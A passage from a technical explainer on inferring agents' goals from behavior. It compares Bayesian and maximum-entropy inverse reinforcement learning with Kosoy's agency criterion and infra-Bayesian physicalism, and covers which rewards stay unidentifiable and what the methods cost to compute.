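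A wrong $\beta$ does no harm by these standards, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward. In the ten-choice example, Count has a fixed scale and can't be rescaled to compensate for a wrong $\beta$, which is why raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 put Constant ahead.

Bayesian IRL also correctly infers the optimal policies for an ε-greedy agent, which makes large and small mistakes equally often. It can fail for a maximum-entropy agent, because such an agent sometimes prefers a worse action that leaves more options open. Suppose one road is worth 1 point, and a turn leads to ten other roads worth 0.9 each. At $\beta=2$, a maximum-entropy agent takes the turn 89% of the time, so Bayesian IRL would wrongly infer that the best road lies beyond the turn.

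None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 takes a small prize now over one twice as large three steps later, because the delayed prize is worth only $2\times 0.7^3 \approx 0.69$ times as much as the small one. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 concludes that the agent values the small prize at no less than $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the large one, when the agent actually values it at half.

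A small error in the transition probabilities can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching A and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching B leaves the action's expected reward unchanged, so the agent's behavior can't reveal whether its reward contains these terms. If the true probability of A is 0.51, the terms no longer cancel and the action's expected reward rises by 20. Skalse and Abate prove that, after any change in the transitions or the discount factor, two rewards that explained the original behavior equally well can be as far apart as the paper's measure of distance allows.

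These are worst cases, and an observer with a prior that favors small or simple rewards would rarely infer terms of plus and minus 1,000. That depends on the prior, because the behavior fits both rewards. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong behavior model could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors.

People violate the standard assumptions in known ways. They tend to discount hyperbolically, so their impatience depends on how soon a reward would come, and they often avoid risk. Ideally, an observer could learn the behavior model and the reward together. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that if a learner tries this from a single stream of behavior and prefers simple combinations of the two, there are always degenerate solutions.

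Kosoy's criterion avoids this problem because it fixes the relation between goal and behavior in advance. The better the agent does at $U$, the stronger the evidence for $U$. We therefore can't use the criterion to recognize an agent that is systematically bad at getting what it wants, such as the coffee drinker who is mistaken about the buttons. Skalse and Abate's theorems apply to models that assign a policy to each reward function, so they don't establish how sensitive the criterion is to smaller errors.

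### Which computations the universe runs

The methods described so far all require the observer to be told which events are the agent's actions and which are its observations. These are easy to identify for a robot with one motor and one camera, but harder for a program that runs on several machines at once or a person who stores much of their memory in a notebook. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the bridge transform removes the need to specify the boundary between agent and environment in advance.

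The transform takes a joint belief about the physical universe and the outputs of various programs, and determines which programs the universe runs. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the idea with the calculation $7\times 9$. If someone works out the answer, or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, the universe has run the computation, because the state of the world is consistent with only one answer. The universe has not run it if the world would look the same whether the answer was 63 or 42.

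The same test finds an agent. Suppose a program outputs L or R, and a mechanical arm swings left or right to match. The arm's position depends on the output, so by this test the universe runs the program, and nobody has to specify that the arm is the agent's body. If the arm is bolted in place and nothing else depends on the output, the arm provides no evidence that the program runs.

The dependence can also be partial. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. The lamp then behaves as if it copied the output 60% of the time and otherwise ignored it. Kosoy and Appel prove that in such cases the program runs with a probability of at least the difference between the two distributions, here 0.6.

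Testing whether the world depends on an output requires treating several outputs as possible without assigning them probabilities. Kosoy explains that with an ordinary probability distribution, the transform would imply that practically every program is always running. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind physicalism, therefore represents beliefs as sets of distributions and evaluates each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

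The transform therefore requires beliefs about both physics and mathematics instead of a boundary around the agent. David Matolcsi, a mathematician who studied infra-Bayesianism for three and a half months under Kosoy's mentorship, points out that hypotheses covering both are no longer short, because they have to include the results of computations and how physics depends on them. Kosoy answers that any agent needs beliefs about computations it hasn't carried out. Matolcsi also struggled to calculate even the simplest example. Ogren, who is married to Kosoy and credits her with the mathematics in his article, considers the lack of a learning theory the largest remaining gap. No one has yet proved that an agent of this kind can learn a good model from experience.

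### From feature lists to all computable goals

IRL can only find goals that the observer's representation can express. The taxi model had 22 features. If drivers also avoided streets near schools, and no feature recorded this, the model would have treated the detours as noise or attributed them to a feature such as road type. Giving each state its own reward avoids having to choose features, but leaves as many unknowns as states. If the behavior doesn't depend on a particular state's reward, the estimate of that reward comes entirely from the prior.

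Kosoy's criterion considers every computable utility function, so the observer can't leave out the right one if it is computable. But the observer must choose the universal computer that determines the description lengths. If Count took 8 bits instead of 4, its net score would fall from 2.54 to −1.46, below Constant's −1. Choosing a universal computer with no short way to express counting would therefore have much the same effect as leaving the feature off the list.

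In the physicalist version, a goal is a loss function that depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. This lets an agent care about things it will never observe. Ogren adds that this definition gives all agents' goals the same domain, so one can ask whether two agents want the same thing. If goals refer to each agent's own actions and observations, this question is hard even to define.

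This choice assumes that everything worth wanting can be expressed in terms of computations, which Matolcsi doubts most people would accept. He notes that timing doesn't matter under the theory, so simulating a person's life with a thousand years between moments would be as good as an ordinary life. Running the same experience twice also counts no more than running it once.

### Can anything be worse than nothing?

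The original physicalist theory also imposed the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make an outcome worse. The worst possible outcome is therefore a universe that runs no programs the agent cares about. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, nothing is worse than death, and an extra copy of itself never makes the outcome worse.

The restriction arises because the bridge transform can establish that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel wanted this property because a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further programs. But the agent also prepares for the worst case, so it has to assume that any program it considers bad may already be running.

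Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that can only experience being in a red room or a green room. Suppose the agent likes the green room a little and dreads the red one.

| Rooms known to occur | Loss if no others occur | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 5 |
| Green | −1 | 4 |
| Red | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

In the last column, the red room makes no difference because the agent assumes the worst about it anyway, so a policy that avoids the red room ties with one that enters it. Even if the observer guesses the right losses, avoiding the room adds nothing to the agency score. The observer can explain the avoidance only by finding something else the agent gained from it.

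Human preferences seem to violate the principle, since people can easily imagine lives worse than death and worlds worse than an empty one. Kosoy and Appel acknowledged this when they introduced the theory. They considered whether the theory was wrong, whether an agent can ever be certain that death is the end, and whether one should accept the consequences. They thought the most plausible answer was that only perfect physicalists have to obey the principle, and that there is no reason evolution would have made humans perfect physicalists. This answer may save the theory as an account of ideal agents, but it doesn't help anyone use the theory to infer what humans want.

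In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, Matolcsi argues that the problem also arises outside physicalism. He assumes only that harm grows less than proportionally with the number of identical copies of a victim. Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. A worst-case reasoner assumes that the unobserved parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, already contain countless copies of this torture, so one more adds almost no harm. It assumes there are no hidden copies of the ice cream, because those would be good, and it therefore accepts the deal.

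Kosoy replied that Matolcsi's argument works only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes this assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties, which she conjectures are important for learning. She has also suggested that an agent in a finite universe would create little suffering, because it would take up room that could be used for something better. Matolcsi found this too weak a safeguard and called physicalism a failed framework because of the principle.

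He wrote this before the 2025 revision, which removes the principle. Ogren's article replaces the original transform with a conservative one. Roughly, the new transform keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs no more programs than the beliefs about physics require. The agent can then conclude that a program isn't running. In the two-room example, the losses stay at 0, −1, 5 and 4, so avoiding the red room counts as an achievement.

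However, the conservative transform doesn't guarantee, as the original did, that learning more never adds new possibilities. Ogren gives an example with one program, two possible results and one possible state of the physical world. An agent that knows nothing about how the results relate to the physical state concludes that the program isn't running. If it then narrows its beliefs to one of the two results, it concludes that the program is running, which it had ruled out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in their original article and expected it to interfere with learning. Nobody yet knows whether it does, because there is no learning theory for physicalist agents.

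The principle never applied to the cartesian version of Kosoy's criterion, where utilities can be arbitrarily negative. The table lists what the observer must supply for each method.

| Input | Bayesian IRL | Maximum-entropy IRL | Kosoy's criterion, cartesian | Kosoy's criterion, physicalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Any observed pairs of state and action | Complete trajectories for feature matching | The whole policy | The source code and the policy it carries out, including its use of the envelope |
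| Environment model | Transitions, to compute optimal Q-values | Transitions or a simulator, to compute expected features | The value of any policy that $\xi$ may draw | Joint beliefs about physics and the results of programs |
| Boundary between agent and world | Given | Given | Given | Not needed |
| Link between goal and behavior | Softmax with inverse temperature $\beta$ | Maximum entropy, with $\beta$ or the scale of the weights | Rank among policies from $\xi$ | Rank among policies from $\xi$ |
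| Candidate goals | Usually a reward for each state, with a prior | Usually weights on chosen features | All computable utilities, given a universal computer | Loss functions over which programs run, originally with nothing worse than an empty universe |

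## Which goals each method cannot tell apart

Even if the observer has the right environment model, behavior model and $\beta$, and can watch the agent indefinitely, several goals will still explain the agent's behavior equally well. Under the two noisy-maximizer models, those goals differ only in a few specific ways. Kosoy's criterion leaves many more goals tied and relies on the complexity penalty to choose between them.

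### All the rewards behind one noisy policy

An observer who sees the agent in every state often enough can work out its policy $\pi(a|s)$ from how often it takes each action. Cao and colleagues determine which reward functions produce that policy under the maximum causal entropy model. Take any discount factor below 1, any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then gives the agent the policy $\pi$ and the soft values $v$:

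$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

One half of the proof starts from the soft Bellman equations, which give $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a|s) = Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V^{\text{soft}}(s)$. Writing out $Q^{\text{soft}}$ and solving for $R$ gives the formula with $v=V^{\text{soft}}$, so every reward that produces $\pi$ has this form.

For the other half, start with any $v$ and define $R$ by the formula. If the next states have the values $v$, then the Q-value of action $a$ is $v(s)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a|s)$. The probabilities sum to 1, so

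$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)} = v(s)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a\pi(a|s) = v(s),$$

and $v$ solves the soft Bellman equations. No other function does. Suppose $V$ were a second solution, and let $M$ be the most by which it exceeds $v$ in any state. Raising the values of the next states by at most $M$ raises the soft value of a state by at most $\gamma M$, so $M\leq\gamma M$. Since $\gamma<1$, $M$ can't be positive. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that $v$ never exceeds $V$, so the two are equal.

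The policy therefore contains no information about $v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. Because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, the policy fixes only $n(k-1)$ of these numbers and leaves $n$ free.

Two rewards that produce the same policy differ by a term of the form $v(s)-\gamma\sum T\,v(s')$. This is potential shaping, usually written as adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each step, with the potential $\Phi=-v$. Along a history these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, so all histories with the same starting state gain the same amount. Potential shaping can therefore change when the reward arrives, but not which histories the agent prefers. For example, Count could give the agent a point after each R, or nothing until the end and then a point for every R it has played.

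Goals that differ only on histories that can't happen in an environment lead to the same behavior there, but can lead to different behavior if the environment changes. Suppose an agent is in a hall where door 1 leads to a library and door 2 to a kitchen. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for being in the library has the same effect as a reward of 0.9 for going through door 1. If a builder swaps the two rooms, an agent rewarded for being in the library switches to door 2, while one rewarded for going through door 1 still uses door 1.

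### Optimal agents reveal less than noisy ones

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) allow the reward to depend on the next state as well. The reward can then change in a second way without changing the agent's behaviour. This is called redistribution over successor states, and it covers any change that keeps the average reward of each action the same. For example, the reward for a transition that never occurs, such as reaching the kitchen through door 1, can take any value.

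They prove that the full policy of a maximum causal entropy agent determines its reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, and that the softmax policy of Bayesian IRL leaves exactly the same freedom. In the softmax model, the policy reveals how far each action falls short of the best one. This shortfall replaces the first term in the formula above:

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\max_b\pi(b|s)} + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

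The two models can infer different rewards from the same policy, but each is equally uncertain about its answer.

An optimal policy leaves much more open. Suppose the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. The average reward of each action can then be anything of the form

$$R(s,a) = \Psi(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\Psi(s') - d(s,a),$$

where $\Psi$ is any function of the state and $d$ is zero for the actions the agent takes and any positive number for the others. If an optimal agent always plays ten Rs, the observer learns that R is better than L at each step, but not whether it is better by 0.001 or by 1,000. A noisy agent reveals the size of the difference through how often it errs. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern in data where people compare two trajectories. Noisy comparisons contain more information about the reward than perfect ones, provided that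 the noise has exactly the assumed form.

If we assume that the agent takes every optimal action, we can also rule out the zero reward for any agent that avoids some action, because every action is optimal under a zero reward.

An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can't determine the scale of the reward either, because behavior depends only on $\beta$ times the reward. An observer who sees only trajectories learns nothing about the rewards of states the agent can't reach. A noisy agent eventually visits every state it can reach, but an optimal agent may avoid some of them forever, and then the observer knows only that their rewards aren't high enough to make a visit worthwhile.

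### Ties under the agency criterion

Kosoy's rule scores a utility function $U$ using only its complexity $K(U)$ and $p(U)$, the total probability under $\xi$ of the policies that do at least as well as the agent according to $U$. Before the complexity penalty, two goals tie whenever they have the same $p(U)$, even if the policies counted for each goal are different.

A matching goal gives one point for each choice that agrees with a target sequence. Count is the matching goal whose target is ten Rs. Ten targets differ from the agent's sequence, RRRRRRRLRR, in exactly one place. One is ten Rs, and the other nine have an L in the eighth position and one more L elsewhere. The agent scores 9 on each of these goals, and for each goal 11 sequences score at least 9, so $p(U)=11/1{,}024$ for all ten. Both noisy-maximizer models also give all ten goals the same likelihood ratio, which is 38.9 when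 $\beta=2$.

Only the prior can distinguish them. Suppose an assistant takes over the ten choices and considers all ten targets equally probable. At each step, nine of the ten targets match the agent's choice, so the assistant earns the most points on average by copying the agent, including the L. It corrects the L only if the prior favors Count. If the other nine targets take 13 bits each, as Copy does, the prior makes Count 512 times as probable as each of them and about 57 times as probable as all nine combined.

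More runs would soon separate these goals under the noisy-maximizer models, but not always under Kosoy's criterion. Suppose the agent plays R with probability 0.9 at every step. Its average score is 9 under Count and 8.2 under the goal with target LRRRRRRRRR. No single sequence scores between 8.2 and 9, so 11 sequences do at least as well as the agent under each goal. With a uniform $\xi$ over sequences, the two goals therefore tie no matter how many runs the observer sees. A $\xi$ that also includes randomized policies can separate them.

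All goals for which the agent is the unique optimum also tie, with the highest possible agency score, which is 10 bits in the example. Three such goals are Copy, the matching goal with the agent's own sequence as its target, and a goal that gives 1 point for that sequence, half a point for ten Ls and nothing otherwise. These goals lead to different behavior if the first button breaks and always produces an L. Under Copy, the agent no longer cares what it plays, while under the matching goal it makes the other nine choices as before, and under the third goal it plays Ls.

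Finally, the criterion often can't distinguish a utility function from one that ranks histories in the same order. For example, Count and $\text{Count}^2/10$ both range from 0 to 10, and the same 11 sequences do at least as well as RRRRRRRLRR under either. The maximum-entropy model at $\beta=2$ gives the squared version a likelihood ratio of only 18.1, because going from ten Rs to nine loses 1.9 points instead of one. More data would make the difference obvious, since the agent would play ten Rs in 79% of runs under the squared version and in 28% under Count.

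This tie matters when outcomes are random. Suppose an assistant can secure seven Rs for certain, or toss a coin for either ten or two. The certain option scores higher under Count (7 points against an average of 6), but the coin toss scores higher under the squared version (an average of 5.2 points against 4.9). Kosoy's criterion uses expected utility, so it could separate the two goals based on the agent's choices in gambles like this one, but the ten-choice example contains no gambles.

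### Does strong agency determine the goal?

Kosoy expects ties to become less of a problem for strong agents. She doesn't think a rock has any particular utility function, so the goal inferred for a rock should depend on the choice of universal computer. For a policy with a very high agency score, she hopes the inferred goal barely depends on that choice.

Her formal conjecture concerns the extreme case of AIXI, the ideal planner with a Solomonoff prior. Suppose the same policy is AIXI's policy for two computable utility functions, $U_1$ and $U_2$. The conjecture is that the two are then locally equivalent. This means that every infinite history has some finite beginning such that, for all histories that share it,

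$$U_1 = \alpha\,U_2+\beta_0 \quad\text{with } \alpha>0.$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta_0$ may vary from one beginning to another.

A reader objected that the conclusion seemed too strong, because squaring a utility function leaves its maximum in the same place. Kosoy replied that squaring changes the expected utility of uncertain outcomes, which is a good answer if the agent faces enough gambles. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent's preferences between all lotteries over trajectories fix the total reward of each trajectory up to scale and an added constant. The Solomonoff prior contains every computable environment, which gives a reason to expect many gambles.

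The reader's second objection was that in Go, changing the value of a strange position from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't change the winning strategy if good play never leads there. Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture false as stated, and gave a simpler counterexample. In her example, a utility function has values between 0 and 1, and there is an action that the optimal policy doesn't take. Setting the utility of everything that follows that action to zero can only make the action worse, so the policy is still optimal. But the original and changed functions aren't equivalent after that action.

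She suggested several repairs. One is to let utility depend only on the agent's observations, not its actions. Another is to use instrumental reward functions, which depend on how the environment would respond to the agent from then on. She also considered weakening the conclusion.

Another reader found a counterexample to the version with observations only. Let $n$ be the length of the run of one particular observation at the start of a history. Two utilities, such as $1-2^{-n}$ and $1-3^{-n}$, can both increase with $n$ but at different rates. Neither is a rescaling of the other, but both are highest if the run never ends. Under a suitable prior, repeating one action forever prolongs the run, so the same policy is optimal for both.

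This policy is very simple, so its agency score is low, whereas Kosoy's hope concerned agents with high scores. The reader suspected that the problem also affects uncomputable policies but had no example. So the original conjecture is false, observations alone do not repair it, and a version that also requires a high score remains open.

Kosoy had earlier conjectured that if two combinations of goal and beliefs both give an agent a high enough score, then a policy that is optimal for one is nearly optimal for the other, even if their utilities differ. This would be more useful to an assistant. She came to think that her formal statement of this conjecture was false too, though another version might be true.

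A method that infers an agent's beliefs together with its goal cannot always tell which of the two explains a choice. A person who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely and slightly dislike getting wet, or think rain is unlikely and strongly dislike getting wet. A 50% chance of losing 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 5 points have the same effect on the decision, because the expected loss is 0.5 points in both cases. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility.

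### Splitting behavior into a goal and a planner

All the results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns goals into behavior. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer this too. They represent it by a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

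Any reward function is then compatible with $\pi$, since some planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. An assistant with no further information can't limit its loss by being cautious either. For every policy it could follow, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and any reward function.

One might hope that simplicity would exclude the absurd pairs, but Mindermann and Armstrong show that some of them are among the simplest. Every compatible pair is a description of $\pi$, because one can compute $\pi$ by applying the planner to the reward. Conversely, a few extra bits turn a description of $\pi$ into any of three degenerate pairs:

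- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does.

No compatible pair can be shorter than any of these by more than a constant. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any pair also gives a pair that is about as simple and produces the same behavior. In the ten-choice example, an agent that likes Rs and usually succeeds in choosing them behaves the same as one that hates Rs and usually fails to avoid them.

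Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proof, that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which regularities in behavior are biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Paying more for better chocolate is a preference, while paying more because of an irrelevant number is a bias, but the policy alone doesn't show which is which. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

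Simplicity can't tell a pair from its reversal. It also doesn't favor the reasonable pair over the degenerate ones, because the reasonable pair has to specify what counts as a bias and the degenerate pairs don't. A critic compared the problem to physics, where scientists separate simple laws from complicated initial conditions without much trouble, but that analogy would help only if the reasonable pair were a particularly short description of behavior.

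Kosoy presented her work on goal-directedness as a challenge to Armstrong's thesis that nobody can deduce preferences from behavior alone. Her criterion fixes the planner in advance and penalizes complicated goals. The table applies this criterion to the goals from four absurd explanations of RRRRRRRLRR, ignoring the roughly one bit of complexity that reversing a goal adds.

| Absurd explanation | Goal | $g(U)$ in bits | Net score |
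|---|---|---|---|
| Plays this sequence whatever the goal | Constant | 0 | −1 |
| Greedily matches its own sequence | One point per match | 10 | −3 |
| Tries to match it and always picks the worst action | Minus one point per match | 0 | −13 |
| Hates Rs and usually fails to avoid them | Minus Count | 0.001 | −4 |

Count has a net score of 2.54, so the criterion rejects all four. Fixing the planner rules out the two reversed explanations, and the complexity penalty rules out the greedy one.

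Another researcher questioned Kosoy about the greedy explanation, because a little extra code can turn any policy into a reward for following it. Kosoy replied that her measure rules out such rewards because they are about as complicated as the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong compare the total length of planner and reward, which can't be much less than the policy's length, whereas Kosoy's measure favors goals that are much simpler than the policy.

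Kosoy's reply shows that a definite rule can avoid the known degenerate solutions. It doesn't refute the theorem, because her rule, that agents do well at what they want, doesn't come from the behavior. Mindermann and Armstrong call such a rule a normative assumption and conclude that inference needs one, so they and Kosoy disagree less than it seems. The remaining dispute is whether her assumption is good enough for people, whose mistakes are often systematic.

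A rough calculation suggests that the agency criterion may mistake a person's biases for goals. Suppose a person makes 1,000 two-way choices, and a bias causes 20 of them to go wrong. With a uniform $\xi$, the person's agency score is about 862 bits for their actual goal and 1,000 bits for a goal that treats the 20 mistakes as preferences. The criterion selects the second goal if describing the bias takes fewer than 138 extra bits. A bias with a simple description, such as always giving in to the nearest temptation, would take far fewer.

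### What narrows the set

If the observer knows the planner, watching the agent in a second setting can separate goals that predict the same behavior in the first. Let $d$ be how much the agent in the hall prefers door 1 to door 2 for its own sake, and $r$ how much it prefers the library to the kitchen. Its behavior depends on $d+\gamma r$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=2$, an agent with $r=1$ and $d=0$ takes door 1 in 86% of cases, and so does one with $r=0$ and $d=0.9$. If $\gamma$ falls to 0.5, the first agent takes door 1 in 73% of cases, while the second still takes it in 86%. For the first agent, the observer can now solve $d+0.9r=0.9$ and $d+0.5r=0.5$ for $d$ and $r$.

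Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two maximum causal entropy agents have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities. The closed form gives the reward in terms of each agent's policy and values, and the two results must agree for every state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ linear equations for $2n$ unknown values. If the two settings differ enough for these equations to have rank $2n-1$, the reward is determined up to an added constant. An observer who knows both environments can check the rank in advance. If no reward function fits both policies, one of the observer's assumptions is wrong.

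The hall alone doesn't meet the condition, because if an agent always ends up in one of the two rooms, we can't tell whether it likes both or dislikes both.

Settings that are too similar are not very useful in practice, because small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the estimated reward. If each equation is off by 0.01, the estimate of $r$ is off by at most 0.05 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but can be off by 2 with 0.9 and 0.89.

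A deadline can replace the second setting. With one step left, the agent in the hall has no time to spend in the library, so its choice depends only on the doors. With more time, its choice also depends on the rooms. Cao and colleagues prove that one agent in one environment is often enough if the reward for a step doesn't change over time and the observer knows the final reward, if there is one. For example, if actions have certain outcomes and the agent can stay in its initial state or reach every other state within $m$ steps, a deadline of at least $m+1$ steps is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The method fails in an environment that strictly alternates between day and night, because adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from every nighttime reward never changes what the agent does.

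If the agent is optimal, the observer needs to see it in more environments. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can choose the environments, and who rules out constant rewards, can determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to scaling and an added constant. This result does not carry over to an agent whose planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, is unknown. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that a planner can misinterpret the reward in every environment, so watching the agent in more of them may not reveal the reward.

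Instead of collecting more behavior, the observer can use a prior. A common choice favors sparse rewards, which have few nonzero values. This doesn't help in the hall, because a reward for the library and a reward for door 1 each have one nonzero value. But if five doors in different places lead to the library, explaining the agent's behavior takes either one reward for the library or five for the doors, so the prior favors the library. This is a sensible guess, but the observer hasn't confirmed it from behavior, and the agent may like all five doors.

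The observer can also ask for comparisons between short pieces of trajectories, including single steps and empty pieces. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, though this again requires the right noise model and $\beta$. They also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something that the other leaves open. However, most sources from a single environment leave similar ambiguities.

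### When the ambiguity matters to an assistant

An assistant doesn't need to know the exact reward if the same action is best under every remaining candidate. Skalse and colleagues use this test to decide whether a data source is good enough for a given use. Potential shaping and redistribution don't change which policies are optimal in the environment where the observer collected the data. An assistant that acts only in that environment, with the same options as the agent, can therefore safely use any candidate reward that either noisy-maximizer model leaves.

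There may be no guarantee in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever average rewards we choose in the new environment for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function produces all of them and still fits the old behavior perfectly. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state, but the hall example shows that simpler rewards can also fail when someone rearranges the rooms.

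An assistant with more abilities than its user faces a similar problem. It can take actions that the user never took, and Kosoy's counterexample does not determine the value of what follows those actions. Under her criterion, the assistant also may not be able to tell how the user values gambles, unless the user's behavior already showed how they handle risk.

The scale of a utility function matters when an assistant has to weigh one person's goal against another's. If it doesn't know either person's $\beta$, it can't tell from their behavior whose preferences are stronger. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* addresses a version of this problem, in which the AI would be uncertain who its user is. She suggests a bargain between the possible users using John Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains over a fallback policy. For a given fallback, multiplying one user's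 utility by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. But her proposed fallback is the policy with the highest average utility across the possible users, and that average depends on scale.

The table lists the changes to a goal that each method cannot detect, even with correct inputs and unlimited data. The last column leaves out the complexity penalty, which can still distinguish goals with the same agency score.

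| Change to the goal | Optimality alone | Bayesian IRL | Maximum causal entropy | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to every history | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
| Potential shaping | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
| Redistribution over successor states | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
| Multiplying by a positive number | Undetected | Undetected if $\beta$ is unknown | Undetected if $\beta$ is unknown | Undetected |
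| Changing how much suboptimal actions lose | Undetected | Detected | Detected | Undetected if the agent is optimal |
| Rescaling that keeps the order of histories, such as squaring Count | Undetected if nothing is random | Detected | Detected | Undetected if nothing is random |
| Switching to another goal at which random policies do as well equally often | Undetected if the agent is optimal for both | Detected | Detected | Undetected |

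## What can be computed, and at what cost

With ten choices and four candidate goals, an observer can calculate every number by listing all 1,024 sequences. With 100 choices there are about $10^{30}$ sequences, so an observer of realistic behavior needs methods that avoid listing them all. Kosoy's criterion requires finding short descriptions of goals and estimating how rarely random policies do well. Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL require planning instead, because they have to calculate how an agent with each goal would behave.

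### Searching for simple goals

$K(U)$ is uncomputable, so an implementation of Kosoy's rule needs a restricted language of goals in which every program stops and the observer can list programs in order of length. A goal's length in such a language can far exceed its true complexity. For example, in a language with sums but no loops, counting the Rs in 1,000 choices takes a formula with 1,000 terms, so Count would take thousands of bits and rank below Constant.

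The observer's search is finite because the agency score has a maximum. In the ten-choice example, the maximum is 10 bits and Count has a net score of 2.54, so only a goal shorter than 7.46 bits could beat Count. A prefix code has at most 128 programs of 7 bits or fewer, and a computer can check them all. For the agent that goes right 900 times out of 1,000, the maximum under a uniform $\xi$ is 1,000 bits and Count's net score is 531. A better goal could then be up to 469 bits long, which allows up to $2^{469}$ programs, too many to check.

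The alternative is to search selectively. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use language models to write reward functions as code and improve them through an evolutionary search, guided by an expert's trajectories. They tested the method on simulated robots, grid-world instructions and tasks in Android apps, and report that the recovered rewards were accurate and led to strong policies. An observer could use a similar search to propose goals for Kosoy's criterion, subtracting the length of each goal's program from its score. The search could find a good short goal but couldn't prove that no better one exists.

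### Estimating the tail probability

To estimate $p(U)$, the observer draws policies from $\xi$, runs each one in the environment model and counts those that do at least as well as the agent under $U$. This requires no planning. In chess, for example, it is easy to play a random game, though nobody can compute perfect play. The observer can reuse the same draws for every candidate goal by rescoring them.

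The difficulty is that good policies are rare. With $n$ draws, the relative error of the estimate is typically

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}},$$

so an error of 10% takes about $100/p$ draws. For Count in the ten-choice example this is about 9,200. For an agency score of 40 bits it is about $10^{14}$, which would take three and a half years at a million policies per second. Accepting a larger error doesn't help much, because the observer still needs at least a few successes, and each takes $1/p$ draws on average.

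Importance splitting, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events, replaces one very rare event with a series of common ones:

1. Draw $N$ policies from $\xi$ and score them under $U$.
2. Set a threshold that about half of them reach, and record the exact fraction.
3. Discard the policies below the threshold and copy the others until there are $N$ again.
4. Change each copy at random several times, in a way that would leave the distribution $\xi$ unchanged, and undo any change that takes a policy below the threshold.
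5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher threshold until it reaches the agent's own score. The product of the recorded fractions, including the fraction that reaches this last threshold, estimates $p(U)$.

For Count, the thresholds could be 5, 7, 8 and 9 Rs. The true fractions are 0.62, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.20, and their product is $11/1{,}024$. If the random changes make the copies practically independent, a score of $g$ bits takes about $g$ rounds and the relative error is about $\sqrt{g/N}$. A 40-bit score with a 10% error therefore takes about 40 rounds of 4,000 policies. With 20 changes to each policy per round, the observer evaluates 3.2 million policies instead of $10^{14}$.

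Splitting works only if fairly good policies lead to better ones. Copy gives zero to every sequence except the target, so there are no intermediate thresholds. The observer can calculate $p(U)$ directly for Copy, but many goals have neither partial credit nor a convenient formula for $p(U)$. Suppose $U$ gives 1 to every sequence that satisfies a complicated logical condition and 0 to the rest. Calculating $p(U)$ exactly then means counting the sequences that satisfy the condition, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general.

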